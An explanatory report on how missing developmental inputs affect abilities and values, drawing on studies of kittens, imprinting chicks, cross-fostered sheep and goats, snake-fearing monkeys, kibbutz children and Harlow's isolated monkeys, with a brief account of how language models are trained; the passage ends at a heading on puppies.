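# What happens to a learner's values when its training lacks the inputs its design expects

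## What it means for a learner to expect an input

Many animals need certain experiences to develop normally. A kitten's visual cortex needs patterned light, for example, and an infant monkey needs companions. These experiences are expected inputs, which a learner's design relies on to produce its normal result but does not supply. Biologists and psychologists have studied for decades what happens when an expected input never comes. They know most about the effects on abilities, especially sight, and less about the effects on values, meaning what an animal or a person lastingly seeks, avoids, prefers or cares about. A similar question now arises for AI systems, whose developers rely on training data to supply much of what the design leaves open.

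### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wanted to know how cells in the visual cortex acquire their very specific responses. They were also puzzled that children born with cataracts often see poorly for life, even after a surgeon has removed the clouded lens. Wiesel (1981) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, that raising kittens in total darkness proved difficult, so they sewed eyelids shut instead. A closed lid lets light through but blocks shapes, and cortical cells respond to contours but hardly at all to overall brightness. At first they closed only one eye and kept the other as a control, so that they could compare two eyes in the same animal.

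Kittens that spent their first three months with one eye closed were blind in that eye when it was opened. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reports that about 84% of the cortical cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded from would normally respond to either eye. After the closure, very few responded to the deprived eye. Its signal was reaching the cortex but failing there. In monkeys that had gone through the same procedure, Wiesel found nothing in the retina to explain the blindness, and the cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex had shrunk but still responded briskly.

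When Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of an adult cat for three months, they found no effect. This half of the experiment made it famous, but as Mitchell and Maurer point out, it rested at first on one cat. Later evidence supports the result reasonably well. Four cats whose deprivation began at a year old showed no significant shift in ocular dominance, and neither did a six-year-old monkey after eighteen months with one eye shut. People who develop cataracts as adults generally see normally after surgery, even if they had the cataracts for years.

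The closed eye lost its influence on the cortex largely because the other eye was open. If disuse alone were the cause, closing both eyes should have been at least as bad for each. When Hubel and Wiesel tested this, the effect was much milder. More than half of the cells still responded to both eyes, although less well than normal, according to the review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987) describe this competition between the eyes in *Experience and Brain Development*. Nerve fibres from the two eyes at first overlap in the cortex. In normal development, both sets retreat until they occupy alternating bands of about equal width. When one eye is closed, its fibres retreat further than usual, and those of the open eye keep more of the area the two sets had shared.

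Textbooks often call this a takeover, but Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the word is misleading. Most of the cells already received signals from both eyes, so closing one eye strengthened an existing input from the other. Wiesel's tracings do show the open eye's nerve endings filling wider bands than normal, which is more than a change in signal strength. But if Greenough and colleagues are right about the early overlap, many of those endings were also there from the beginning. Either way, experience selected among connections the animal had already grown.

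How much damage a missing input appears to do depends on what is measured. Closing both eyes does less damage than closing one to sharpness of sight and other simple visual tasks. But Mitchell and Maurer report that, among people who had cataracts early in life, those deprived in both eyes do worse than those deprived in one on harder tasks, such as seeing the overall direction of a field of moving dots.

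### Why a design would leave something out

A kitten that misses a few weeks of ordinary seeing may never see properly. Greenough and colleagues offer a reason why natural selection would not have removed this weakness. Genes need only lay down a rough outline of the wiring, and interaction with the world then settles the details more finely than a purely inherited plan could. The risk is small as long as practically every young member of the species will have the needed experience, as any mammal with working eyes will see edges and contrasts.

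Researchers call this kind of learning *experience-expectant*. "Expect" here means that the learner's design fits an environment that stayed the same for a very long time, not that the kitten or its cortex anticipates anything. In the most studied brain regions, this fit also has a physical counterpart. The young brain grows more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than it can keep, and activity driven by experience determines which ones survive.

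*Experience-dependent* learning covers information a species cannot expect because it differs from one individual to the next, such as where the food is, who the neighbours are, and the words of the local language. The brain seems to form new connections in response to these experiences. Rats that grew up in large cages with companions and a daily change of toys had 20 to 25% more synapses per cell in the upper visual cortex than rats that grew up alone in bare cages. Adult rats also grow extra branches on their nerve cells after training in mazes. The timing of the experience doesn't matter much, so a rat that has never run a certain maze can still learn it later.

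Greenough and colleagues warn that the two categories may not cover everything, and that early development contains some of both. The distinction is still useful because "lack of experience" can mean two things. A learner that lacks an experience-dependent input is ignorant of something, while one that lacks an experience-expectant input may have developed differently.

Some researchers raised cats that saw only stripes at a single angle, and the animals' cortical cells came to respond mostly to lines near that angle. Others raised cats under a strobe light, so that they saw the world as a series of still pictures, and found few cells that responded to movement. In both cases, the cats' brains organised themselves around the experience they had, rather than leaving a gap where normal vision would have been.

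### Sensitive and critical periods

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an input has more effect than it has before or after. A critical period is a sensitive period after which the input has little or no effect. Usage varies, but most authors distinguish the two by what can still change afterwards. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) distinguishes critical periods by the permanence of their changes, and uses language to illustrate the difference. People can learn a new language well into adulthood, with more effort than a child needs, but someone who never heard certain speech sounds early on loses the ability to tell them apart.

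Hubel and Wiesel at first placed the kitten's critical period between the fourth week of life and the end of the third month. The end date was too early. It was based on a single animal, deprived from the age of four months and examined sixteen months later, after a long period of normal vision in which it could have recovered. Later experimenters closed one eye at eight or nine months and still found changes in some layers of the cortex. The effect disappeared only at about a year of age.

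Different aspects of vision also have different critical periods. Mitchell and Maurer describe an experiment by Nigel Daw and colleagues, who let kittens see through one eye while everything around them moved in one direction, then switched both the eye and the direction. Afterwards, most cells responded mainly to the eye that was open last but preferred the direction the kittens had seen first. By the time of the switch, the critical period for direction had therefore ended in these cells, while the one for eye dominance was still open.

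Timing also matters for repair. Covering a kitten's good eye for nine weeks, starting at five weeks of age, shifted the cortex completely back to the eye that had been closed. The same treatment starting at fourteen weeks changed nothing, although closing an eye at that age can still do harm. The period in which this treatment can undo damage is therefore shorter than the period in which damage can happen. With other treatments, some sharpness of sight can return even after four months of closure.

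When the sensitive period ends depends on experience as well as age. Kittens that live in complete darkness for six months or more remain highly sensitive to the closing of one eye, long after kittens from lit rooms have lost most of that sensitivity. Apparently the period cannot end until some of the expected experience arrives. Sewing both eyelids shut does not prolong the sensitivity in this way, so the delay seems to require a total absence of light.

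Gorzek and Trachtenberg doubt that the period "opens" at all. The standard evidence that it does is that closing one eye in the first week after a kitten's or mouse's eyes open leaves the balance between responses to the two eyes unchanged. But in that week, closing the eye on the opposite side of the head from the recorded cortex also holds back the development of the cells' responses to the open eye. Because the balance only compares the two eyes, it stays the same while the circuit develops abnormally. If Gorzek and Trachtenberg are right, researchers missed an effect of early deprivation for half a century because their measure could not detect it.

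### Missing, harmful and unnecessary inputs

Deprivation here means the absence of an expected input. It differs from the presence of a harmful one, though the two often occur together. Sheridan and McLaughlin (2014), in *Dimensions of Early Experience and Neural Development*, complained that research on childhood adversity had grouped nearly everything under stress. They proposed separating deprivation, the absence of expected cognitive and social input, from threat, the presence of a danger to the child's physical integrity. Neglect is mainly deprivation, and physical abuse is mainly threat.

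Deprivation and threat are easier to separate in theory than in practice. Sheridan and McLaughlin acknowledge that an infant in an institution with no attachment figure lacks an expected input and is also, from the infant's position, in danger. Proxies for deprivation are also a problem. Early work in this line counted low family income as a sign of deprivation. *Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control* summarises more recent work, which treats low income only as something that can make a loss of caregiving more likely. To show that a missing input caused the harm, a researcher has to name the input and measure it directly.

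Some missing inputs do no harm because the design never relied on them. Much of brain development is *experience-independent*. Growing nerve fibres, for instance, find their targets by following chemical cues. Even within one small region, some cells can need experience while others do not. In ferrets, cells in the middle layer of the visual cortex become tuned to the angle of a line without normal vision, but cells in the layers above need normal vision to do so. The need for experience can also differ between species. Mice raised in the dark still develop this tuning. Kittens already have some of it when their eyes open, and seeing patterns builds it further, but they gradually lose it if they see no patterns.

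Finding this out requires a withholding experiment, in which researchers raise or train matched learners with and without one input and compare the results. Examining an adult that developed normally would reveal none of it, because all these cells would work. Hubel and Wiesel's experiment was unusually clean because the matched learners were two eyes of the same animal.

### What counts as a value

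A blind kitten has lost an ability, but the question here is whether a learner's values can fail in the same way, through the absence of something that would normally have shaped them. Answering it requires a definition of "value" that applies equally to a monkey, a child and a language model. In this report, a value is a lasting disposition to seek, avoid, prefer or care about something across situations.

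Each part of that can be tested without settling what the learner feels. An experimenter can give a monkey a choice between two things, then swap their positions, repeat the choice a month later in another cage, and make the favourite harder to reach. If the monkey keeps going to the same thing despite the extra effort, it has a value in this sense. The experimenter can do the same with a child and also ask what the child prefers, though what children say they prefer may differ from what they choose. With a language model, the experimenter can pose the same choice in hundreds of differently worded situations, including some in which nobody has told the model what to do and some in which it has to act rather than answer a question. The model's description of its own values is one more piece of behaviour to compare with the rest. "Care about" is the loosest of the four terms, and in practice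 it means that a learner gives up something else it wants for the sake of the thing.

The definition excludes beliefs. A child who refuses a good meal because someone said it was poisoned has ordinary preferences and a false belief, and better information would change the behaviour at once. The definition also excludes abilities, though in practice a missing ability is harder to tell apart from a missing preference. A monkey that sits apart from other monkeys may not want company, or may want it and not know how to approach. Testing whether it will press a lever to see another monkey could separate the two, since pressing a lever takes no social skill. Similarly, a language model that gives a false answer may have no preference for true answers, or may lack the knowledge to give one.

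A change in what an animal seeks and avoids can be hard to distinguish from a change in what it can perceive. In their study of recovery from visual deprivation, Wiesel and Hubel described a large, husky cat that had led a group of about a dozen during its first three months. It then lost its position and became "meek and cowardly", and eighteen months later it was still subdued and anxious. The cats in this study recovered their sight slowly and incompletely, and a cat that sees badly has good reason to avoid fights. We therefore can't tell from this observation whether the cat's dispositions had changed or it was being sensibly cautious because of its poor sight. To find out, one would have to test it in situations where sight made no difference.

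Values could also go wrong in more than one way. A value might never form, form only weakly, or form well but attach to whatever stood in for the missing input, much as the cortex of a stripe-reared cat organised itself around stripes. This last outcome, substitution, is easy to miss because a learner with a substituted value can be as motivated and capable as any other.

### How a language model learns

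A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the network is trained on text from websites, books and computer code. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is tiny. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in a direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network can produce a plausible continuation of almost any kind of text.

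A language model has no settled character just after pretraining. To predict human writing well, it has to continue a nurse's advice as a nurse would and a swindler's letter as a swindler would. Pretraining leaves it able to produce a great many personas, which are consistent sets of traits and values that it can take on as a speaker.

Midtraining comes at the end of pretraining or just after it. The task usually stays the same, but the text is more selective, with more mathematics, for example, or documents that the developer particularly wants the model to absorb. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one part of post-training, the model trains on conversations in which the assistant replies the way the developer wants. In another, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Together,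 these make the helpful assistant the persona that usually speaks.

When someone attributes a value to a language model, they usually mean a disposition of its assistant persona. One test is whether the disposition persists when the topic, the task or the role that a user asks the model to play changes. The order of the model's training stages can be compared to an animal's early and late experience, and artificial networks that see only blurred images early in training can show something like a critical period. But a kitten is said to "expect" light because its ancestors had light for millions of years, and a language model has no ancestors in this sense. Its developers decide what goes into each stage, and they may assume, without having checked, that the text of an earlier stage contains what a later one needs.

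## How animals get preferences and fears from inputs their design leaves out

A newly hatched chick will follow its mother, but it isn't born knowing what she looks like. It inherits something like a rule to stay close to the first conspicuous thing it sees, which in a nest is almost always a hen. Several other preferences and fears seem to form in a similar way. The animal inherits a way of learning what to seek or avoid, and an outside cue determines what that is. Researchers have removed or replaced the cue for chicks, sheep, goats and monkeys. Doing the same to children would be unethical, but customs in Israel and Taiwan created fairly similar conditions.

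### Chicks that follow boxes

Biologists call the chick's learning *filial imprinting*. Douglas Spalding described it first, as *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* notes, but the ethologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous. When no mother was around, greylag goslings imprinted on Lorenz or on an object such as his boots. According to *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, they could do this only during a sensitive period of 13 to 16 hours. Goslings that had imprinted on Lorenz also showed sexual interest in humans when they grew up.

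Laboratory chicks will imprint on even less likely objects. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes experiments in which chicks saw either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, lit from inside. Experimenters later let the chicks approach either object and measured the percentage of their approach that was towards the familiar one, with 50% meaning no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure was enough to create a preference that lasted at least two days.

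An hour of exposure gave about the same average score as 15 minutes. The next day, the experimenters exposed some of the chicks to the object they had not yet seen. This weakened the original preference, but less so in the chicks that had trained for an hour. Two chicks can therefore show equally strong preferences even though one preference is easier to change.

The sensitive period in chicks falls in the first few days after hatching. It depends partly on thyroid hormones, but extra hormone cannot extend it beyond about ten days. The learned preference can still weaken later. Chicks imprinted on the box or the cylinder preferred it less after living with other chicks.

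Chicks can even get a preference from a cue that bypasses their eyes. In another experiment that McCabe describes, researchers sent electrical pulses into the part of the chick's forebrain that stores imprinting memories, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second, for a total of five hours. When the chicks later saw lights flashing at both rates, they approached the light that matched the rate of their pulses.

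Chicks also have an inborn bias that makes them more likely to choose a hen. Gabriel Horn's group in Cambridge, which included Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis, found that chicks with no visual experience tended to approach a stuffed junglefowl hen rather than a lit red box. In later experiments by Johnson and Horn, chicks preferred an intact hen to a box covered with small, jumbled pieces of a hen's skin. But they showed no preference between the intact hen and one with its body parts in the wrong places, as long as the head and neck were in one piece. They also showed no preference between the hen and a stuffed duck, or even a polecat, which preys on birds. Johnson and Horn concluded that the chicks were attracted to the head and neck, and that those of almost any species would do.

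In *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) objected that most of this evidence was indirect, because a chick that treats two objects alike doesn't show what it likes about either. They first repeated the basic experiment, and 10 of 12 chicks ran further towards the stuffed hen than towards the jumbled one. On average, about 63% of their running was towards the hen, a real but modest preference. Chicks also preferred a duck with its head visible to a duck with its head covered. They showed no such preference when the animal was a polecat, so the bias may be narrower than Johnson and Horn thought.

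The bias itself needs some input. It does not appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator, but it does appear after the mild stress of handling. Rosa-Salva and colleagues also produced it by playing rhythmic music to chicks in the dark, in four 45-minute sessions. Neither handling nor music gives a chick any information about hens. They probably change the chick's level of arousal, which allows an inherited preference to appear.

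A chick's bias makes it approach things that look roughly like a hen, and imprinting then teaches it what a particular hen looks like. McCabe treats these as two separate processes, partly because a drug that impairs imprinting does not affect the bias. Chicks imprint more strongly on objects they already favour, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. If there is no hen, the chick can still imprint on a box.

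### Lambs with goat mothers

Sheep and goats seem to learn from their mothers what a suitable companion or mate looks like. The mother normally belongs to their own species, but Keith Kendrick and colleagues had goats foster 21 newborn lambs and sheep foster 18 newborn kids, as Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* reported. In their 1998 results, the adult males preferred to mate with females of their foster mother's species.

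*Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) describes fostered animals, such as lambs raised by goats, in more detail. They grew up in mixed groups, where they could see and play with their own kind. They still played and groomed like their foster species, but their aggression, climbing, browsing and calls stayed typical of their genetic species. Males preferred females of the foster species even if they had grown up with another animal of their own species. This preference therefore apparently depended on the mother, and having another suitable model was not enough to change it.

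The researchers then moved the animals into flocks of only their own genetic species. After three years, the males' social and mating preferences had hardly changed. The females had started with a weaker preference for the foster species, and within one to two years they would mate only with males of their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the foster species. This sex difference does not seem to depend on the hormones that a male's testes produce as he grows up. Males castrated within two days of birth had a slightly weaker social preference for the foster species, but after a short testosterone treatment their mating preference was the same as that of intact males. The paper suggests that sex hormones had affected the brain before or soon after birth.

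An older experiment suggests something different about how long these preferences last. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers before they had suckled. They housed 15 lambs with 15 kids in mixed pairs, and the rest in same-species pairs. Each pair lived out of sight of the others and drank milk from artificial nipples. At about eight months, each animal was put alone in a pasture with a pen of rams at one end and a pen of male goats at the other. Sheep raised with a goat stayed near the goats about as much as goats did, and goats raised with a sheep behaved like sheep.

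Price and Tomlinson then kept the two species apart and retested the animals after 34 to 90 days. The preferences had reversed, most completely in animals that had spent about two months or more with their own species. By contrast, the preferences of Kendrick's males had not changed in three years.

One explanation is that a mother leaves a more lasting preference than a companion of the same age. But the experiments also measured different things. Price and Tomlinson used only male animals in the pens, so they tested whose company a young male sought, not which females he would court. The penned goats were also livelier than the penned sheep and generally more attractive to the tested animals. Three of 11 sheep that had grown up with sheep clearly preferred the goats. This makes the sheep's early preference for goats slightly less impressive, but the goats' general appeal cannot explain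 why goats from mixed pairs spent more time with sheep than other goats did.

Unlike fostering, which replaces an input, raising males without females removes one. *Rearing bucks isolated from females affects negatively their sexual behavior when adults* reviews evidence that rams from all-male groups mount females less often than rams that grew up with adult females. Male goats raised without females come to treat other males as sexual partners. But bulls and boars seem unaffected by the same deprivation, so even related farm animals differ in how much their design leaves to experience.

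### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes

Wild rhesus monkeys are usually afraid of snakes. In 1980 Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared ten wild-reared monkeys with ten reared in a laboratory. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were considerably afraid of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only very mildly, according to PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*. The laboratory-reared monkeys had lacked the sight of another monkey's fear. In a later experiment, Mineka and colleagues let six monkeys that did not fear snakes watch their parents react to them. Five became afraid, and *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that the fear extended to related objects and new places.

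In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether a monkey would learn to fear anything that frightened its companions. They needed to show a monkey reacting with exactly the same fear to a snake and to something harmless, so they edited videotape. They filmed two frightened monkeys reacting to snakes, then replaced the snakes in the picture with either toy snakes or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys, aged 4 to 11, watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

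Before and after the films, each monkey had to reach over an object to get food. Cook and Mineka timed the reach, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Before the films, neither group showed much fear. Afterwards, the monkeys whose films showed fear of snakes hesitated much longer over toy snakes and were visibly disturbed. The monkeys whose films showed the same fear directed at flowers still reached over flowers quickly.

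In an earlier experiment by Cook and Mineka, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signaled a reward as when toy snakes did, so the flowers were not simply too dull to learn about. But Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues (2019) describe a different problem with flowers in *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* People notice changes in animate things faster than in inanimate ones, so a difference between snakes and flowers may reflect an effect of animals in general rather than of snakes.

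Cook and Mineka's other experiment partly answers this objection. Twenty more monkeys, aged 4 to 17, saw films with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Those that saw a monkey fear the crocodile and stay calm with the rabbit came to fear the crocodile. Those that saw the reverse came to fear neither. Both groups had seen the crocodile and a frightened monkey, so general upset alone can't explain the fear. The monkeys also didn't come to fear every animal shape. Still, one toy crocodile and one toy rabbit are limited evidence. Cook and Mineka admitted that there was little direct evidence that crocodiles had ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, and they could not say which feature of the toys mattered.

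Some neuroscientists describe snake fear as innate. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* cites captive-bred monkeys that feared snakes despite never having encountered one. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* offers a possible reconciliation by arguing that the ability to recognise snakes has an innate basis but stays latent until suitable experience activates it. Infant bonnet macaques, for example, have let go of their mothers and approached snakes fearlessly, and the mothers have quickly grabbed them back. Cook and Mineka's results fit this view reasonably well, because their monkeys were calm at first and then learned to fear only some objects. The mild reactions in the 1980 experiment are also consistent with a weak inborn wariness.

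An infant macaque normally gets the cue from its mother, but Cook and Mineka's animals were mostly adults, and they learned the fear in a few sessions. In related experiments the learned fear lasted at least three months. A monkey that never lived in the wild can also provide the cue. One of the two filmed monkeys had grown up in the laboratory and had learned the fear by watching another monkey. The fear is harder to remove, and when Mineka and colleagues gave eight wild-reared monkeys seven sessions of prolonged exposure to a snake, only three showed large, lasting changes.

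A calm companion can prevent the fear from forming. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly with snakes. They learned less fear, or none, when they later watched a frightened monkey. Mineka and Cook called this "immunization", according to *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*. A monkey that has seen no reaction to snakes and one that has seen a calm reaction may both reach over a snake without hesitation, but watching a frightened monkey will affect the first more.

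### People raised like siblings

Humans cannot directly see who shares their genes. In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together in early childhood become sexually indifferent or averse to each other. Because most of these people are siblings, this cue would usually produce an aversion to incest. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides developed the idea, proposing that the mind uses several cues to estimate how closely related someone is, and that this estimate affects both sexual aversion and willingness to help.

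*Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* reports that the strongest cue that another child is a sibling was seeing one's own mother care for that child as a newborn. A younger sibling cannot have seen an older one receive this care, and so would have to rely on how long the two had lived together. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* provides some independent support for the cue of living together, which it found mattered more to relations between siblings than genetic relatedness did.

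In Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, unrelated children of similar age grew up together in peer groups. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 within a peer group. He concluded that living together between birth and the age of six produced a sexual aversion. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* shows that the data are weak evidence about timing. In eight of the 14 couples, the partners had joined the same group after the age of six. But in 12 of the 14, the partners had been together only after the age of three, so the same reasoning would support a sensitive period that ends at three.

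Even the low total is hard to interpret. A peer group contained only a few possible partners, all close in age, and many people would have married outside it anyway. Marriage is also an imperfect measure of desire, because two people who are attracted to each other may still marry others.

Taiwan provides a better test in one respect, because custom there encouraged marriage between children raised together. In a "minor marriage", a family adopted a young girl, raised her with their son and later married the two. Arthur Wolf found that these women tended to have higher fertility the later they had been adopted, and he concluded that the first three years mattered most. A taboo against marrying a sibling cannot easily explain reluctance in marriages that parents arranged. But fertility is a very indirect measure of sexual interest. Girls adopted as babies may also have differed in health or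 treatment from girls adopted later, and either difference could have affected how many children they had.

More recent questionnaire studies don't settle the question. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, women who had lived longer with a sister reacted more strongly to stories about incest, but women who had lived longer with a brother did not. If living together creates a sexual aversion, time with a brother should affect heterosexual women at least as much. However, the sample was small, and earlier studies did find the expected effect. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people object most to the most genetically harmful pairings, but did not establish whether cultural norms produce the objection.

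The kibbutz and Taiwanese data also cover only one kind of error, in which unrelated children grew up together and so received the cue for kinship. They do not show what happens to siblings who grow up apart. Westermarck's hypothesis predicts that such siblings would lack the aversion, even if they knew they were related and believed incest was wrong.

### Four outcomes of a missing input

If an expected input never comes, the value that depends on it may be absent. Most laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys, for example, had little or no fear of snakes, and they had not developed a fear of something else in its place. The absence was reversible, since adults as old as 17 could still learn a similar fear from a film. Monkeys raised in isolation lacked nearly everything a companion provides, which is a much broader loss than the one narrow cue missing here.

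The learner may instead fall back on a default. A chick that has never seen anything will still tend to approach a hen if something has roused it. This default gives the chick a starting point, but it is broad and fairly weak, and would not let the chick tell its own mother from another hen.

Chicks that follow a red box and rams that court goats are examples of substitution, in which the value attaches to a stand-in for its usual object. If Westermarck was right, kibbutz children who felt about their peers as others feel about siblings are another example.

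When an animal doesn't get the cue its design expects, it may learn a substitute value or none at all, depending on how wide a range of cues it can learn from. Chicks can imprint on almost any conspicuous object, so in an ordinary room they will probably find something. Monkeys learned from their companions to fear snakes and crocodiles, but not flowers or rabbits. This selectivity made them less likely to learn a wrong fear, but it left them with no fear when the right cue was missing. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because it rests on two species and two very different values.

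Finally, a learner might rebuild the normal value from another source. None of the four cases shows this. Kendrick's female sheep and goats did come to prefer their own species, but only after living with it for a year or more, so the normal input had arrived late. Human kin detection comes closer, because a child who has not seen its mother with the newborn may recognize the sibling from living together. But if Lieberman and colleagues are right, both cues belong to the inherited design, and living together is the backup. A true case would be a monkey that had never seen another monkey's fear and came to avoid snakes for some other reason, such as a painful bite, but none of these experiments looked for one.

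## What isolation did to monkeys and dogs

The laboratory monkeys that did not fear snakes had missed one narrow cue. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his group at the University of Wisconsin deprived infant rhesus monkeys of far more, first their mothers and then all company. Other researchers kept puppies away from people or from other dogs. Many of these animals later avoided the company that normal monkeys and dogs seek. Perhaps they never came to want it, or wanted it but were too frightened or too clumsy to get it.

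### Cloth and wire mothers

Most psychologists of the time thought an infant loves its mother because she feeds it. Harlow doubted this, because learned associations with food usually fade once the food stops, whereas attachment to a mother lasts. He had also noticed that his bottle-fed infant monkeys clung to the gauze diapers on their cage floors and had tantrums when someone replaced the diapers.

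In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) separated feeding from touch by giving each of eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers. One was a wooden block covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth, the other was bare wire mesh, and both were warm. Four of the infants could get milk only from the cloth mother, and four only from the wire one. Over 165 days, both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants fed by the wire mother became less interested in it as they grew, whereas the theory that infants become attached through feeding predicts they would become more interested.

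The infants relied on the cloth mother for security as well as comfort. When Harlow put a moving toy bear in the cage, they ran to her, whichever mother had the milk. He also put four of them in a strange room for three minutes at a time. They explored and kept returning to the cloth mother when she was there, and their distress scores were half as high as when she was absent. Without her, they often froze, rocked, or ran around screaming.

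In another test, the infants could open a door to look out of a box. They opened it about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another infant monkey, and no more often for the wire mother than for an empty box. They still favoured the cloth mother six months after Harlow had taken her away.

Monkeys that had grown up without any artificial mother opened the door no more often for the cloth mother than for the wire one, and the cloth mother did not calm them in the strange room. Softness therefore seems to have determined what an infant would attach to, but the infant had to live with the object first. Attachment to a cloth mother is a case of substitution, like a chick following a red box. Most of these comparisons involved only four monkeys in each group.

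### Three, six and twelve months alone

The review *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* distinguishes two kinds of isolation. In total isolation, an infant monkey cannot see, hear, smell or touch other monkeys. In partial isolation, it lives alone in a cage and can see, hear and smell others but not touch them. The best-known report on total isolation is Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow (1965), *Total social isolation in monkeys*. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, cite it as part of their evidence that six months or more of total isolation from birth severely damages later social and sexual behaviour.

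Three months of isolation did much less lasting harm. One or two of the monkeys refused food after their release and died, but the others were playing normally with infants their own age within about a month.

Six months of isolation had very different effects. For eight months after their release, several pairs of isolates met pairs of normal age-mates every day in a playroom. Observers recorded how much each monkey explored, played, and approached, touched or threatened others, and how much it rocked, huddled or clutched itself. The isolates did worse on nearly every measure, and the normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. From the fifth month, however, the isolates began to play with each other and to threaten each other, though they never threatened the normal monkeys.

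Monkeys that had spent twelve months alone showed no such recovery. But the experimenters had to stop this test after ten weeks because the normal monkeys were badly injuring the isolates. The six-month isolates had not begun to play by the tenth week either, so the two groups did not have an equal chance to recover.

Harlow's group later paired eight former isolates, by then about three years old, with unfamiliar monkeys. The isolates were still more fearful than normal monkeys and played less. Those isolated for six months sometimes attacked the strangers, while those isolated for twelve months made threats and showed almost no friendly behaviour.

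Isolated females generally refused to mate, so the researchers impregnated some of them by force. At least two-thirds of those that had spent six to nine months in total isolation ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed them. The surviving infants kept climbing back onto their mothers. Harlow and Suomi report that, from about the fourth month, mothers whose infants had established close contact punished them less than normal mothers do and let them nurse more. These mothers usually looked after their later infants adequately, but most of those that had ignored or abused the first infant for the full six months treated later ones just as badly.

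Harlow and Suomi thought the persistent infants had cured their mothers. This is plausible, but the mothers that improved may have been less disturbed to begin with. Their improvement also didn't extend to mating.

### Younger companions

Harlow's group at first believed this damage was permanent unless the deprivation had lasted less than 90 days, according to the University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*. But the companions they had tried were not very suitable. Normal monkeys of the same age attacked the isolates. Cloth surrogates calmed four other isolates within weeks. These monkeys then began to play when housed in pairs, but their play was clumsy and had hardly improved six months later.

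Harlow and Suomi reasoned that a normal monkey three or four months old would be a better companion, because it would cling to an isolate instead of attacking it and would only just be learning to play. They took four males that had spent their first six months in total isolation and introduced them to four females aged three months. The females had grown up with cloth surrogates and daily playmates. Each isolate spent two hours with a female three days a week, and later the monkeys met in groups of four in a playroom.

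At first the isolates huddled in a corner and the females clung to them. In the home cages, the isolates began to cling back within a week and to play within two. In the playroom, each change took about a month. By the age of one year, the isolates explored, moved about and played almost as much as their companions did. *Monkey Psychiatrists* also reports that their disturbed behaviour had nearly disappeared within six months. Suomi and Harlow published a fuller account in 1972.

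In *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*, McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975) concluded that a rigid critical period could not explain the effects of isolation. A sensitive period still could, since isolation does less harm when it begins some time after birth. Harlow and Suomi's experiment also shows that a repair may fail because of the kind of late input as well as its timing. But the experiment involved only four isolates, all male, and their treatment began soon after their release. It had no untreated isolates, so Harlow and Suomi had to compare the treated monkeys with what they knew of earlier isolates.

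The same treatment worked less well on an adult. In *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey*, Strongin, Gluck and Frank (1977) housed an 11-year-old female, who had spent her first nine months in total isolation, with an infant for 20 weeks. Her social behaviour rose from 0.7% to 16.6% of what they observed. She groomed the infant and slept beside it, and in the tenth week she was nearly as sociable with an unfamiliar infant. But she continued to slap and bite herself. When the researchers moved her in with six other adult isolates, her social behaviour fell to zero for two weeks, and she was still avoiding the others months later.

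Self-harm in adults can decrease. Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, introduced three severely disturbed males to a group of macaques, and two of the males became less aggressive towards themselves. With three animals in this study and one in the other, it is hard to know why the results differed.

### Puppies that had not met people

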